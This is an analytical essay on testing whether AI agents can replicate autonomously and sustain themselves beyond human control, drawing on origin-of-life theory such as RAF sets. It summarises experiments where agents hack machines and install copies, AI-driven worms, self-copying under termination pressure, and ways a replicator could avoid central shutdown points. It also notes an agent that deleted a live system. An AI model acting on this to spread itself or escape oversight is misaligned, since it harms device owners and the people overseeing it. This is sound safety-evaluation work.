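# When an AI-driven process sustains itself beyond human control: criteria from biology and their use in replication evaluations

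## What "self-sustaining" and "beyond human control" mean

AI developers and outside evaluators test whether AI systems can copy themselves to new machines, obtain the computing power and money to run there, and keep going without people. This ability is usually called autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. A developer can switch off a program on its own servers, but the worry is that a program that keeps finding new servers might go on running after everyone responsible for it wants it stopped.

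Tests of ARA mostly break the ability into tasks, such as copying a set of files or opening an account with a cloud company. Scores on those tasks don't show when the whole process would be able to sustain itself. Biologists have spent much longer on the related question of what lets a cell or a network of chemical reactions maintain itself, when a car or a bridge needs someone to maintain it. Some of their answers can be stated mathematically. These may give evaluators more precise criteria, though criteria developed for chemistry could fit software badly.

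### Models, agents and the machines they run on

A trained language model is a file of numbers, often many billions of them, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which largely determine what output the model gives for an input (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Inference means running the trained model to get an output, and it takes computing power, usually from graphics processors (GPUs). Some developers keep their weights secret, while others release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download.

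A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files, with little or no human oversight. An ordinary program wrapped around the model makes this possible. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, calls this program a "scaffold" or "harness". The program includes the fixed text that frames the task and the code that finds commands in the model's output and runs them.

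Copying an agent therefore means copying its prompts, weights and harness, which is how *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) defines a full copy. Even a full copy is only a set of files on a disk. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines to point out that copying a file requires an operating system, which the file does not contain. So it helps to count only units, meaning active AI systems that can help add more systems. A lineage is a unit together with the copies it starts, their copies and so on.

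There can be more copies than units. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built a tiny language model that writes out a program, which trains a new model to write out the same program. Hintze sampled 60 offspring programs over three generations. Of these, 43 were exact copies and 17 contained errors, all fatal to further reproduction. Counting every offspring program as a unit would have overstated the number of units by more than a third.

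An agent also needs a machine, which it can rent, borrow or seize. A cloud company that rents a server to the agent can cut it off for not paying. A person or firm that lends the agent a machine because it is useful to them can take the machine back. If the agent breaks into a machine, the owner can shut it out but may not know it is there.

Some agents hold no model weights. They run a small harness on one computer and send each request to a model on a company's servers. Such an agent could copy its harness a thousand times, and the company could still stop every copy by refusing the requests. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating outside human control, calls this the inference chokepoint. It rates the chokepoint as the most reliable place to look for such systems, because a few cloud providers handle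 most of the strongest models' traffic. An agent that runs its own weights on its own machine avoids the chokepoint and is much harder for outsiders to observe.

### Two conditions

A process is self-sustaining if it continues without deliberate upkeep from outside. It is beyond human control if no one is both willing and able to stop it in time. A process can meet either condition without the other, though people discussing rogue AI tend to conflate them.

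A process can be self-sustaining or beyond human control without being both. A forest fire in its first hour sustains itself, because its heat dries out the next trees and sets them alight for as long as it meets fuel, but a crew with a water tanker can still put it out. A farm subsidy that a legislature has to renew every year does not sustain itself, because it would end the first year the money failed to arrive. Yet it can run for decades if the members who want to end it lack the votes and those with the votes depend on the farmers, since nobody is then both able and willing to stop it.

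A process can be self-sustaining even if it relies on things people supply for other purposes, because the definition excludes only deliberate upkeep. A computer worm needs electricity from power stations, for example, but their operators run them to supply a city. If such background supplies counted as upkeep, nothing would be self-sustaining. Hintze makes this argument against critics who say that language models cannot be alive because they depend on machines and code they did not make. No known organism builds itself from nothing. Humans, for example, need amino acids that their bodies cannot produce. Self-replicating programs likewise need an interpreter to run them.

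That reply is right, but if we let the surroundings supply enough, even a sheet of paper next to a photocopier can look like a self-replicator. A claim that a process sustains itself should therefore list the supplies it takes for granted. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) offers such a list for self-improving AI, which would draw only on computing resources, power and access to data, with no continuing human intervention. The same paper argues that improving particular components under human direction is a radically different achievement.

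The definition of "beyond human control" above is narrower than some in the literature. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. By that definition, a chatbot that gives erratic answers is already out of control, even if its developer could shut it down in a minute. Stopping a process is different from steering it, and when a process is spreading, whether people can stop it is more urgent. Besides the developer, cloud companies, machine owners and governments may be able to act.

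People may fail to stop an AI process because nobody has the means, because those with the means decline to use them, or because they act too late. The second case fits what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "passive loss of control", in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that their control erodes. People can act too late even when the AI depends entirely on its operator. Bollinger and colleagues describe an incident in December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, assigned a routine bug fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The company was running the agent and could have stopped it at any moment, but did not do so before the deletion.

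### Six test cases

The distinction is easy to draw for forest fires and subsidies. Harder cases are more useful for judging a theory of self-maintenance, and six of them, from chemistry to heavy industry, test different parts of such a theory.

A candle flame's heat melts and vaporises wax, and the vapour burns to produce more heat. The flame needs no tending, though anyone can blow it out. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) compares a flame with a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell. All four can show stable or recurrent behaviour, but they differ in where the standard for "staying as it is" comes from. A designer chose the thermostat's setting, whereas a cell makes the enzymes and membrane that keep it a cell. The flame makes only heat, and its wick came from a factory. A theory that puts the flame and the cell in one class is probably too loose to be much use for understanding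 software.

A virus depends on its host cell for building blocks, its entire metabolism and copying machinery, yet viruses reproduce and evolve very successfully. Software is in a similar position, since it runs on chips and networks that other people built. A theory of self-sustaining processes strict enough to exclude viruses would also exclude nearly every AI agent, including the ones that spread.

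A computer worm is malicious software that spreads by copying itself to other computers, without anyone having to direct it. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that WannaCry could exploit only a fixed list of weaknesses, so owners could halt it by patching them. The patch had existed for months before the attack, but too few owners had applied it in time. Since a worm can spread unaided without any intelligence, spreading alone cannot be what makes an AI-driven process new.

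**An agent that pays its own server bill.** Suppose an agent sells a service, earns more than its server costs, and pays the rent each month. Its customers want the service and the cloud company wants the rent. Neither is trying to keep the agent running, so it sustains itself under the definition above. But it is also among the easiest on this list to stop, because the cloud company can close its one account.

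Guan and colleagues built a limited version of a lineage of agent copies on many machines. Their worm was driven by an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. It ran without human direction for seven days at a time on an isolated network of 33 machines, which they had seeded with common security weaknesses. Across 15 runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines and reached up to seven generations. Captured machines with a GPU ran the model and answered queries from copies on weaker machines, so no single machine was essential.

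The worm generated a new approach for each target, whereas WannaCry used a fixed list. This adaptation came from the model's reasoning during the attack, not from evolution. Hintze notes that a model that copies its weight file makes a perfect copy, which leaves no variation for natural selection to act on. Guan and colleagues call the threat self-sustaining, and their runs support that description as long as vulnerable machines remain. The runs provide much less evidence about control, because the team left out concealment and built in features to contain the spread.

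Cheap hardware could make such a lineage harder to remove. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied household devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on eight of the nine hardware types they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when chaining them together. Stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to be slow, doubling over days, and hard to shut down because it would have no central point. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) wrote in October that AI agents had already broken into systems and out of containment, but that full escape remained hypothetical.

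**An industry run entirely by AI and robots** would mine the ore, make the chips, generate the power and build more machines. No such industry exists. It is a useful test case because it is the only AI case in which the process makes its own hardware, and so could outlast the human economy. Its factories would be large and easy to find, which would make it easier to stop, though perhaps not by much if people had come to depend on its output.

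### Where the biological accounts come from

Researchers on the origin of life ask whether a network of reactions produces all the catalysts that drive it, given some basic ingredients. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as autopoietic, meaning that they produce their own components and boundary. Later theorists ask whether a system rebuilds the structures that channel its processes. López-Díaz and Gershenson define autonomy in roughly this way, and allow matter and energy to come from outside. Other researchers use information theory to ask how well a system's own past predicts what it does next, compared with its surroundings. Evolutionary biologists look for reproduction with heritable variation, and population biologists compare the rate of reproduction with the rate of loss. Whether AI qualifies depends on which account is used. Hintze judges that language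 models are not so different from organisms if life means keeping order by consuming energy, but that they lack the metabolism and membrane that the chemist Tibor Gánti thought essential. Hintze also judges that they come close to autopoiesis because they already write code and training data for other models. This last judgment seems generous, because people still supply so much of the hardware, power and direction.

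### Indicators and thresholds

An indicator is something an evaluator measures. A threshold is the value at which a decision changes, such as the decision to release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a risk threshold as a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk and triggers specific actions once a system exceeds it. Guan and colleagues' worm spread to 61.8% of the network on average. That figure is a fairly informative indicator, but a developer can't determine from it whether to worry at 20% or at 90%.

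A few indicators have a natural dividing line. For example, a lineage should grow if each unit adds, on average, more than one new unit before it fails or someone shuts it down, and should die out if each adds fewer than one. But a sensible threshold for action may be well below that line, because measurements are rough, models improve between tests, and a response takes time to organise.

The conditions of a replication test matter as much as the success rate. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* separates propensity, whether a system seeks to replicate, from capability, whether it would succeed if it tried. It cites an earlier experiment in which agents with direct access to the target machine, using the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, replicated in 70% of attempts. If a developer set a limit of 50%, it would be much stricter under those conditions than for agents that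 had to break in first.

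## How replication and resource acquisition are tested, and where the thresholds lie

The usual definition of ARA comes from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can, on its own, make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its weights and harness on new machines and improve itself, and recognise when a strategy has failed so that it can try another.

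Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape out of their definition of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). A system that could never steal its own weights from its developer can still qualify, because somebody else might leak or steal them. ARA is mostly about whether a process can sustain itself. Whether anyone could stop it is a separate question, though they expected that large numbers of copies outside human control would make the risks much harder to bound.

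### The first threshold and the first tasks

A more exact version of the threshold, also from 2023, places an agent in an unmonitored data centre with a machine, an internet connection, its own weights and harness, and a modest amount of money. To pass, the agent must earn more than it spends, use the surplus to set up replicas that start with roughly the same resources it had, and become plausibly hard to shut down. The condition about starting resources matters because an agent that spent its last dollar on one copy would have reproduced its files, but the copy would have no money to do the same.

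No laboratory can test all of this, so the threshold requires less. The agent only has to go from one copy to a few and cope with ordinary changes, such as a closed website or a new spam filter, but nothing much bigger. Where a live test would be unsafe, evaluators assume circumstances that favour the agent. The full test would still be expensive and involve many judgement calls, so the proposal uses sets of short tasks with clear instructions instead. For instance, a developer might promise that no agent built on its models could complete half of the borderline tasks.

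Kinniment and colleagues built an early set of 12 tasks that were deliberately easier than ARA itself. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to modifying an open-weight model so that it could handle longer texts. Four agents attempted them, three running on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. The agents succeeded in nine of the 48 runs, four of them on the password search. No agent got an open-weight model running on a rented server, although one rented the server and downloaded relevant code.

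Another task was to make sure that the agent's own harness would restart after a crash. The Claude agent guessed wrongly where the harness was, then tried to test its work by killing the process. If the real harness had been on that machine, the agent would have shut itself down.

People intervened in these runs more than the scores reflect. For most tasks, the evaluators gave the agents account credentials, because agents often failed to create accounts. When a model refused a task, an overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to it, because the aim was to measure ability, not willingness. In one run of more than a hundred actions, about 6% were refusals that the overseers overrode.

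Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from ARA, which seems right given that the tasks the agents failed were much easier than ARA itself. The researchers didn't extend this conclusion to the next generation of models, and they warned that a better harness or further training could make the same models more capable. Agents have since improved so much that the scores are out of date, but evaluators still split ARA into parts and supply whatever a given part doesn't test.

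### Testing the components

The UK's AI Security Institute took this approach much further in April 2025 with a test suite called RepliBench. It covers four domains: obtaining model weights, obtaining money and computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running for a long time. The institute divided these into 20 families containing 86 tasks and tested five models on them.

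The main score is pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, pass@10 equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. An agent needs a *p* of only about 6.7% to reach 50% on a task. This standard is sensible for an agent that can retry without penalty, but very lenient where a failed attempt alerts a machine's owner or gets an account closed.

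The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when the institute used only the hardest task versions. Models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves. They struggled to pass identity checks at banks and cloud companies and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving quickly.

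An agent's failure on one component is strong evidence that it can't replicate only if replication requires that component. Identity checks, for example, obstruct an agent that tries to rent a server but not one that breaks into somebody else's, and Guan and colleagues' worm never had to pass one. The agent may also have failed because of a poor harness or too few attempts, as Kinniment and colleagues warned.

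Passing a test of every component doesn't show that an agent could complete the whole process. Suppose replication takes five steps in a row and an agent manages each of them 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes all five about 8% of the time. Real steps probably aren't independent, because mistakes in one step carry over to the next, while an evaluator normally starts each task from a clean machine.

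The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the best models' success rate on tasks testing components of replication at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. The institute still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed, and it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

Google DeepMind had tried a more informative way to score failures. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) tested Gemini 1.0 models on what it called self-proliferation tasks. When an agent failed, a human expert picked the best of several proposed actions at each step, and the team measured this help in bits of information. An agent that needed only a few bits was close to succeeding alone. This comes close to measuring how much of the process people still supply. Unfortunately, the later tests of complete copies report only success rates.

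### Testing a complete copy

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai thought that testing sub-tasks separately had made developers too relaxed about replication. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both reported that their models managed only a few of the sub-tasks involved. To pass the Fudan team's test, a running AI system had to create a separate system with the same functions, without human help, and the copy had to be still running afterwards. In late 2024 the team reported that Llama 3.1 70B did this in 50% of trials and Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. In 2025 it reported that 11 of 32 systems could do it, including some with only 14 billion parameters.

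The two sets of results are compatible because the tests posed different problems. The Fudan agents started on a machine that already held their weights, and they had to copy files, start a program and fix errors as they came up. They didn't have to earn money or find another computer. Critics pointed out how little the task involved, but the results showed that by 2025 this part of ARA was no longer much of an obstacle.

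The Fudan team measured its agents against a "red line" that Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on in Beijing in March 2024, under which no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. An easy copy on a single machine crosses that line but falls far short of METR's threshold, which includes paying for the copy.

Most of these agents copied themselves because they were told to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested whether agents would make copies without being asked. They put 21 models in charge of simulated computer services and applied pressure, such as a heavy load or a threat of termination. They scored each model on how often it started more copies than its job required, and how many more. Over half of the models scored above 0.5, the researchers' safety limit. *Frontier AI Risk Management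 Framework in Practice*, a technical report from February 2026, includes self-replication among its main risks and also tests copying under this kind of pressure.

These studies add evidence about propensity, which is missing from tests where agents simply follow instructions. But some of the excess copying may just be bad estimation, as when an agent starts twelve servers where eight would do because it is poor at judging the load. The operator has also given the agent the machines and permission to use them, so a high score doesn't show that it could have obtained either.

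Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the dangerous abilities of AI agents, tested copying together with gaining access to a machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), its researchers told agents to take over another computer on a closed network and install a working copy there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B each in 33%, and the older Qwen3.5-122B in 6% to 19%.

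The researchers checked whether a replica worked by sending it prompts and seeing if it answered, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. They also tried chains, in which the replica became the attacker in the next stage.

Claude's 81% measures how well it can direct an agent to set up some other model. Claude and GPT-5.4 can't literally have copied their own weights, as Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* says the successful models did, because their developers keep those weights secret. The next generation would depend on the model Claude had installed. If that were Qwen3.6-27B, which succeeds a third of the time, the chance of two successful steps in a row would be roughly 27%. The runs directed by Qwen models are a better test of self-replication, even though their scores are lower.

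The conditions also favoured the agents. The website Live in the Future points out that the targets ran an application that a competent administrator would have patched, and had GPUs that could run the model. The harness approved every command without human review. An outside expert told Futurism that the results might look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

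### Replication on household devices

Palisade's copies needed powerful GPUs, which are expensive and fairly easy to track. Zhou and Freeman investigated whether a replicator could manage without them in a study for Anthropic published on 12 October 2026. The study contains several experiments, which need to be kept distinct because a different model did the work in each.

One experiment tested only the hardware. Zhou and Freeman bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters among them. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) explains that no single box could have held the model in its 4 GB of memory. Together they ran it at 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so a 500-word answer would take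 nearly half an hour. The researchers set up the boxes themselves, according to *Claude团队又搞事* from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. So the experiment shows that such hardware can run a fairly capable model, but not that an AI could set it up.

A smaller model runs faster but makes more mistakes. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tried a model with 1 billion parameters on one cheap home computer, which also had 4 GB of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens per second, over thirty times as fast as the TV boxes. But when Saxton asked it to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of permitted devices, it produced the command anyway.

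The result of eight hardware types out of nine comes from a second experiment, which tested whether a small model could get inference running on unfamiliar hardware. The small model was Qwen3.5-9B, but it was installing a different model, Llama3.1-8B (Red Code, *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices*, 2026). Still, Qwen could adapt to what it found, as Guan and colleagues' worm could. It read the error messages and tried something else.

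When an agent got stuck, Zhou and Freeman's harness started a new one and gave it the earlier agent's error logs, notes and list of attempted strategies. In a test over six generations, the success rate rose from 45% in the first to between 61% and 84% in later ones, although the model's weights didn't change. Letting agents ask a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, for advice brought no measurable improvement. 华尔街见闻 suggests that this was because the small model couldn't come up with useful questions.

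The notes complicate Hintze's argument that perfect copies of a weight file give natural selection no variation to act on. Notes can differ from copy to copy, and a copy with better notes should succeed more often. But a "generation" in this test was a new attempt at setting up a device, so the improvement came from retrying with better information. It is not yet known whether notes would also improve along a lineage spreading from machine to machine.

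The end-to-end test used eight cloud machines imitating Android devices on an isolated network. The team started a worm on one machine and left it to reach the others. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines, including the one it started on, in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test completed all the steps.

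GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout. It installed Llama3.1-8B on each machine, which could answer prompts but didn't direct the spread. Zhou and Freeman forecast a replicator with no central point to shut off, but switching off that server would have stopped the one they tested entirely.

They forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, if they keep improving at their historical rate. Such a model could run on the devices it spread to, but it would be slow. Red Code estimates that preparing a device would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with the larger Gemma model.

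A network of AI copies on such devices would also have rather little computing power for its size. A criminal network called Kimwolf once infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes. At 15 boxes per copy, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that their total computing power would equal only about 40 high-end data-centre GPUs. Internet providers could also try to detect the network by looking for large files passing between devices that don't normally communicate.

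Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected on X that "the experiment was engineered to succeed". He noted that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had been told to spread, and that the target machines were open to them. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considered the threat less novel than it seems.

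Zhou and Freeman had already conceded much of this, calling their tests simplified. According to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), they had removed some security steps. Saxton notes that they described the network results as an upper bound and wrote that they did not yet have a full rogue replicator.

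Kurtzer's facts are right, but the experiment still has value. Evaluators have to tell an agent what to do when they test its capability, and they can reasonably assume access when they test whether it can set up inference. The objection weakens the forecast more. If a small model matched GLM-5.2, it would have done so on a network with some of the security removed, so the result wouldn't show how many real devices it could reach.

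### Written thresholds

Companies mostly moved away from replication thresholds while these results were getting stronger. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter protections for any model that showed early signs of autonomous self-replication. It defined those signs as a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks. A reader soon asked Anthropic to stop defining the ability by the score, since a model might have the ability even if Anthropic's evaluators failed to bring it out.

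In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this threshold with a checkpoint: the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up its preparations, whereas the old threshold had automatically triggered stricter protections. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped replication entirely, according to Live in the Future. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, puts sabotage first among its threat models for autonomy. Anthropic researchers published the TV-box study eight months later.

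OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had a category for model autonomy. One way for a model to reach the highest level, "critical", was to be able to "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction. Because it requires the model to make a profit, this is probably the closest any company's threshold has come to describing a self-sustaining process.

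In April 2025 OpenAI moved ARA from its tracked categories, which have thresholds and required safeguards, to its research categories, which have neither. It said the research categories did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Because a risk must be measurable, a vague definition can keep it off the tracked list, whether or not that is why ARA was moved.

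The same revision described ARA as including both the ability to acquire resources for further operation and the ability to resist shutdown. These correspond to the two conditions that are often conflated. A lineage of agents might fund its own operation for years without resisting shutdown, and a test that scored the two abilities jointly would count that lineage as failing.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, also had a level for replication, which a model would reach if it could acquire resources and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". Requiring the model to sustain its copies makes this stricter than the Fudan test, and requiring rented hardware would exclude both Palisade's agents and the TV-box worm. The next version, in February 2025, dropped the level. Another revision, in September 2025, put more emphasis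 on models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication as one of several possible causes. Developers who sign the code must assess the risk of losing control and set their own measurable levels for deciding whether it is acceptable. The code does not set a success rate or number of copies at which replication becomes unacceptable.

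| Document | Replication at first | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 50% on a set of tasks triggers stricter protections (2023) | A checkpoint on software tasks (2024), then no replication threshold (February 2026) |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Profitable survival and replication counts as "critical" (2023) | A research category without a threshold (April 2025) |
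| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Sustaining extra copies on rented hardware (2024) | Level removed (February 2025) |
| EU Code of Practice | One possible cause of loss of control (2025) | Developers set their own levels |

One argument for what the companies did is that a model that could automate AI research, or sabotage its developer from within, would be dangerous even if it never copied itself to an outside machine. Another is that replication tests may look less urgent to a developer whose largest models can run only in data centres. Kinniment and colleagues addressed part of this case in 2023, arguing that a large enough population of copies could do serious harm with ordinary methods such as blackmail.

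Another limit of company thresholds is that they apply only to the company's own models. In Anthropic's network test, the directing model came from Z.ai and the installed model from Meta, so no version of Anthropic's policy would have delayed the release of either.

### What the pass marks leave out

A pass usually means that a new copy has answered a prompt. This doesn't show that the copy can make another one, or that the third will be as capable as the first. Even if each generation succeeded 81% of the time with one attempt, ten generations in a row would succeed only about one time in eight. More attempts per copy would greatly improve those odds, but an evaluator can't tell from a success rate how many attempts a copy would get. Most evaluations stop after the first copy. The main exceptions are Palisade's chains and Guan and colleagues' worm, which reached seven generations.

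These tests also had nobody taking machines back while the agents were spreading, whereas real owners restart devices, install updates and throw old hardware away. Such losses matter most for slow replicators. If a TV box takes 28 hours or more to prepare and its owner switches it off every night, the agent will never finish unless it can save its progress and resume. A test network of eight machines that are always on can't show whether an agent would do that.

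Evaluators generally also pay for the machines. RepliBench has tasks on obtaining money and tasks on keeping a copy running, but an agent can pass both without earning enough to cover its running costs. Separate benchmarks measure how much agents can earn. A worm running on stolen devices has no rental costs, but it still uses computing time and electricity, and a device that suddenly becomes slow or hot may attract attention.

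A single success rate also hides who supplied what, and the tests differ a lot in this respect.

| Test | What directs the copying | What arrives on the new machine | What the evaluators supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, server task | GPT-4 or Claude, on the developer's servers | An older open-weight model | A cloud account and the instruction |
| Fudan | An open-weight model | A copy of the same model, on the same machine | The weights, the machine and usually the instruction |
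| Palisade | Claude, GPT-5.4 or a Qwen model | An open-weight model and a harness | Vulnerable targets with GPUs, and the instruction |
| Zhou and Freeman, network test | GLM-5.2, on a separate server | Llama3.1-8B and a harness | The server, open targets and the instruction |

Withdrawing one of these supplies can have different effects. Zhou and Freeman's worm stops at once without the server, even if it has reached many machines. A Fudan agent that has already received its instruction could continue without the evaluators, but only until its one machine ran out of memory.

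## Autocatalytic sets: when a network produces everything that drives it

An evaluator who has listed everything a process uses still has to work out which of those things it could lose and still continue. This is easy to do by eye for three or four steps, but an AI agent's steps, tools and alternative routes could make a much longer list. Origin-of-life researchers face the same problem with chemical reactions and have a method that works on networks of thousands of reactions.

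The method grew out of an idea that the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman published in 1971. A catalyst is a molecule that speeds up a reaction without being used up. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had suggested in 1890 that a molecule might catalyse its own formation. Kauffman thought that a group of molecules could do this collectively, so that A helps to make B, B helps to make C, and C helps to make A. *Molecular Diversity Required for the Formation of Autocatalytic Sets* points out that no molecule in such a group needs to copy itself. The group as a whole can still reproduce, so life might have begun with metabolism, before genes existed.

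Kauffman also argued that such groups should be common. Suppose molecules are chains made from a few kinds of link, and every chain has the same small chance of catalysing any given reaction. If longer chains can form, there are many more chains that might catalyse each reaction. Beyond a certain maximum length, a self-sustaining group becomes almost certain.

The argument is weakest in assuming that each chain has a fixed chance of catalysing any given reaction. As the number of reactions grows, each chain would catalyse a huge number of them, which real molecules don't do. Whether the argument holds depends on how much catalysis a self-sustaining group needs, and working that out requires an exact definition of such a group.

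### The definition

Hordijk, a computer scientist, and the mathematician Mike Steel published the standard version in 2004. Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, describes a reaction system with four parts:

- *X*, the items, which in chemistry are types of molecule
- *R*, the reactions, each of which turns some items (its inputs) into others (its outputs)
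- *C*, the catalysis assignments, a list of which item can catalyse which reaction
- *F*, the food set, meaning the items that the surroundings supply

The definition also needs a buildable set, which Hordijk calls the closure of the food set. It starts as the food set. Whenever it contains all the inputs of a reaction, that reaction's outputs are added, until nothing new can be added. Catalysts are not required at this stage.

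A non-empty group of reactions is an RAF set (reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated) if every reaction in it has all its inputs and at least one of its catalysts in the buildable set, when only the group's own reactions are used to build that set. *Autocatalytic sets in a partitioned biochemical network* (2013) gives examples of groups that fail. One contains a reaction with no catalyst, another contains a reaction whose catalyst comes only from outside, and a third needs an input that it has no way to make.

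The set can be built without regard to catalysts, even when two molecules catalyse each other's formation, because a catalyst only speeds up a reaction that would sometimes happen anyway. One of the two molecules will eventually form by chance, and from then on each catalyses the formation of the other. *Autocatalytic sets in polymer networks with variable catalysis distributions* (2016) describes this as a random waiting time before the set exists in practice. The length of the wait is not part of the definition.

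### Finding the largest set

The algorithm starts with all the reactions and computes the buildable set. It deletes every reaction that has an input missing from that set or no catalyst in it. The deleted reactions may have made things that other reactions needed, so the algorithm recomputes the buildable set and checks again, stopping when a pass deletes nothing.

Hordijk's example has six reactions. One has no catalyst, so the algorithm deletes it on the first pass. That reaction made the only catalyst for another, so the algorithm deletes that one on the second pass. The remaining four are an RAF set.

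The reactions that remain at the end form the largest RAF set in the system, and if none remain, the system has no RAF set. This is because the algorithm never deletes a reaction that belongs to an RAF set. The other reactions in the set are enough to provide its inputs and a catalyst, and extra reactions don't change that.

The algorithm avoids checking every possible group of reactions, of which there are 2^*n* in a network of *n* reactions. Each pass except the last deletes at least one reaction, so there is at most one more pass than there are reactions. Within a pass, working out the buildable set takes at most about |*R*| sweeps through |*R*| reactions, with up to |*X*| items to compare for each reaction. The total work therefore grows at worst in proportion to |*X*||*R*|³. This is polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. On a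 simple model of chain molecules, the average running time grew more slowly than the square of the network's size. A free program called CatlyNet implements the algorithm.

### Random chains and a real bacterium

That simple model represents molecules as strings of 0s and 1s, which reactions join or cut. Each string has a small chance of catalysing each reaction. In *Autocatalytic sets in E. coli metabolism*, Sousa, Hordijk and colleagues (2015) summarise earlier simulations, which found that RAF sets are very likely to exist once each molecule catalyses between one and two reactions on average. With strings of up to ten digits, there are about 2,000 molecules and 16,000 ways to join two of them, so each molecule needs to catalyse only about one joining reaction in 10,000. Kauffman's argument still holds, because it doesn't need molecules that catalyse everything. The result is also the same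 when a few molecules do most of the catalysing.

This number does not apply to software, because the model assigns catalysts at random, whereas people write programs for particular purposes and a language model's abilities are strongly related. For example, a language model that can install software on one machine can probably do it on many.

Sousa and colleagues then applied the algorithm to the metabolism of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Their network had 1,826 reactions and 1,199 types of molecule, 438 of them in the food set. The largest RAF set contained 1,787 reactions, or 98% of the network. A bacterium is one of the clearest examples of a self-sustaining process, so a definition that excluded most of its metabolism would be hard to defend.

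The researchers also removed catalysts one at a time. The molecule PRPP catalyses only one reaction in the network, but removing it shrinks the RAF set by 1,377 reactions. The cell needs PRPP to make NADH, a more widely used catalyst, so reactions that depend on NADH are lost too. The number of steps an item takes part in is therefore a poor guide to how much depends on it.

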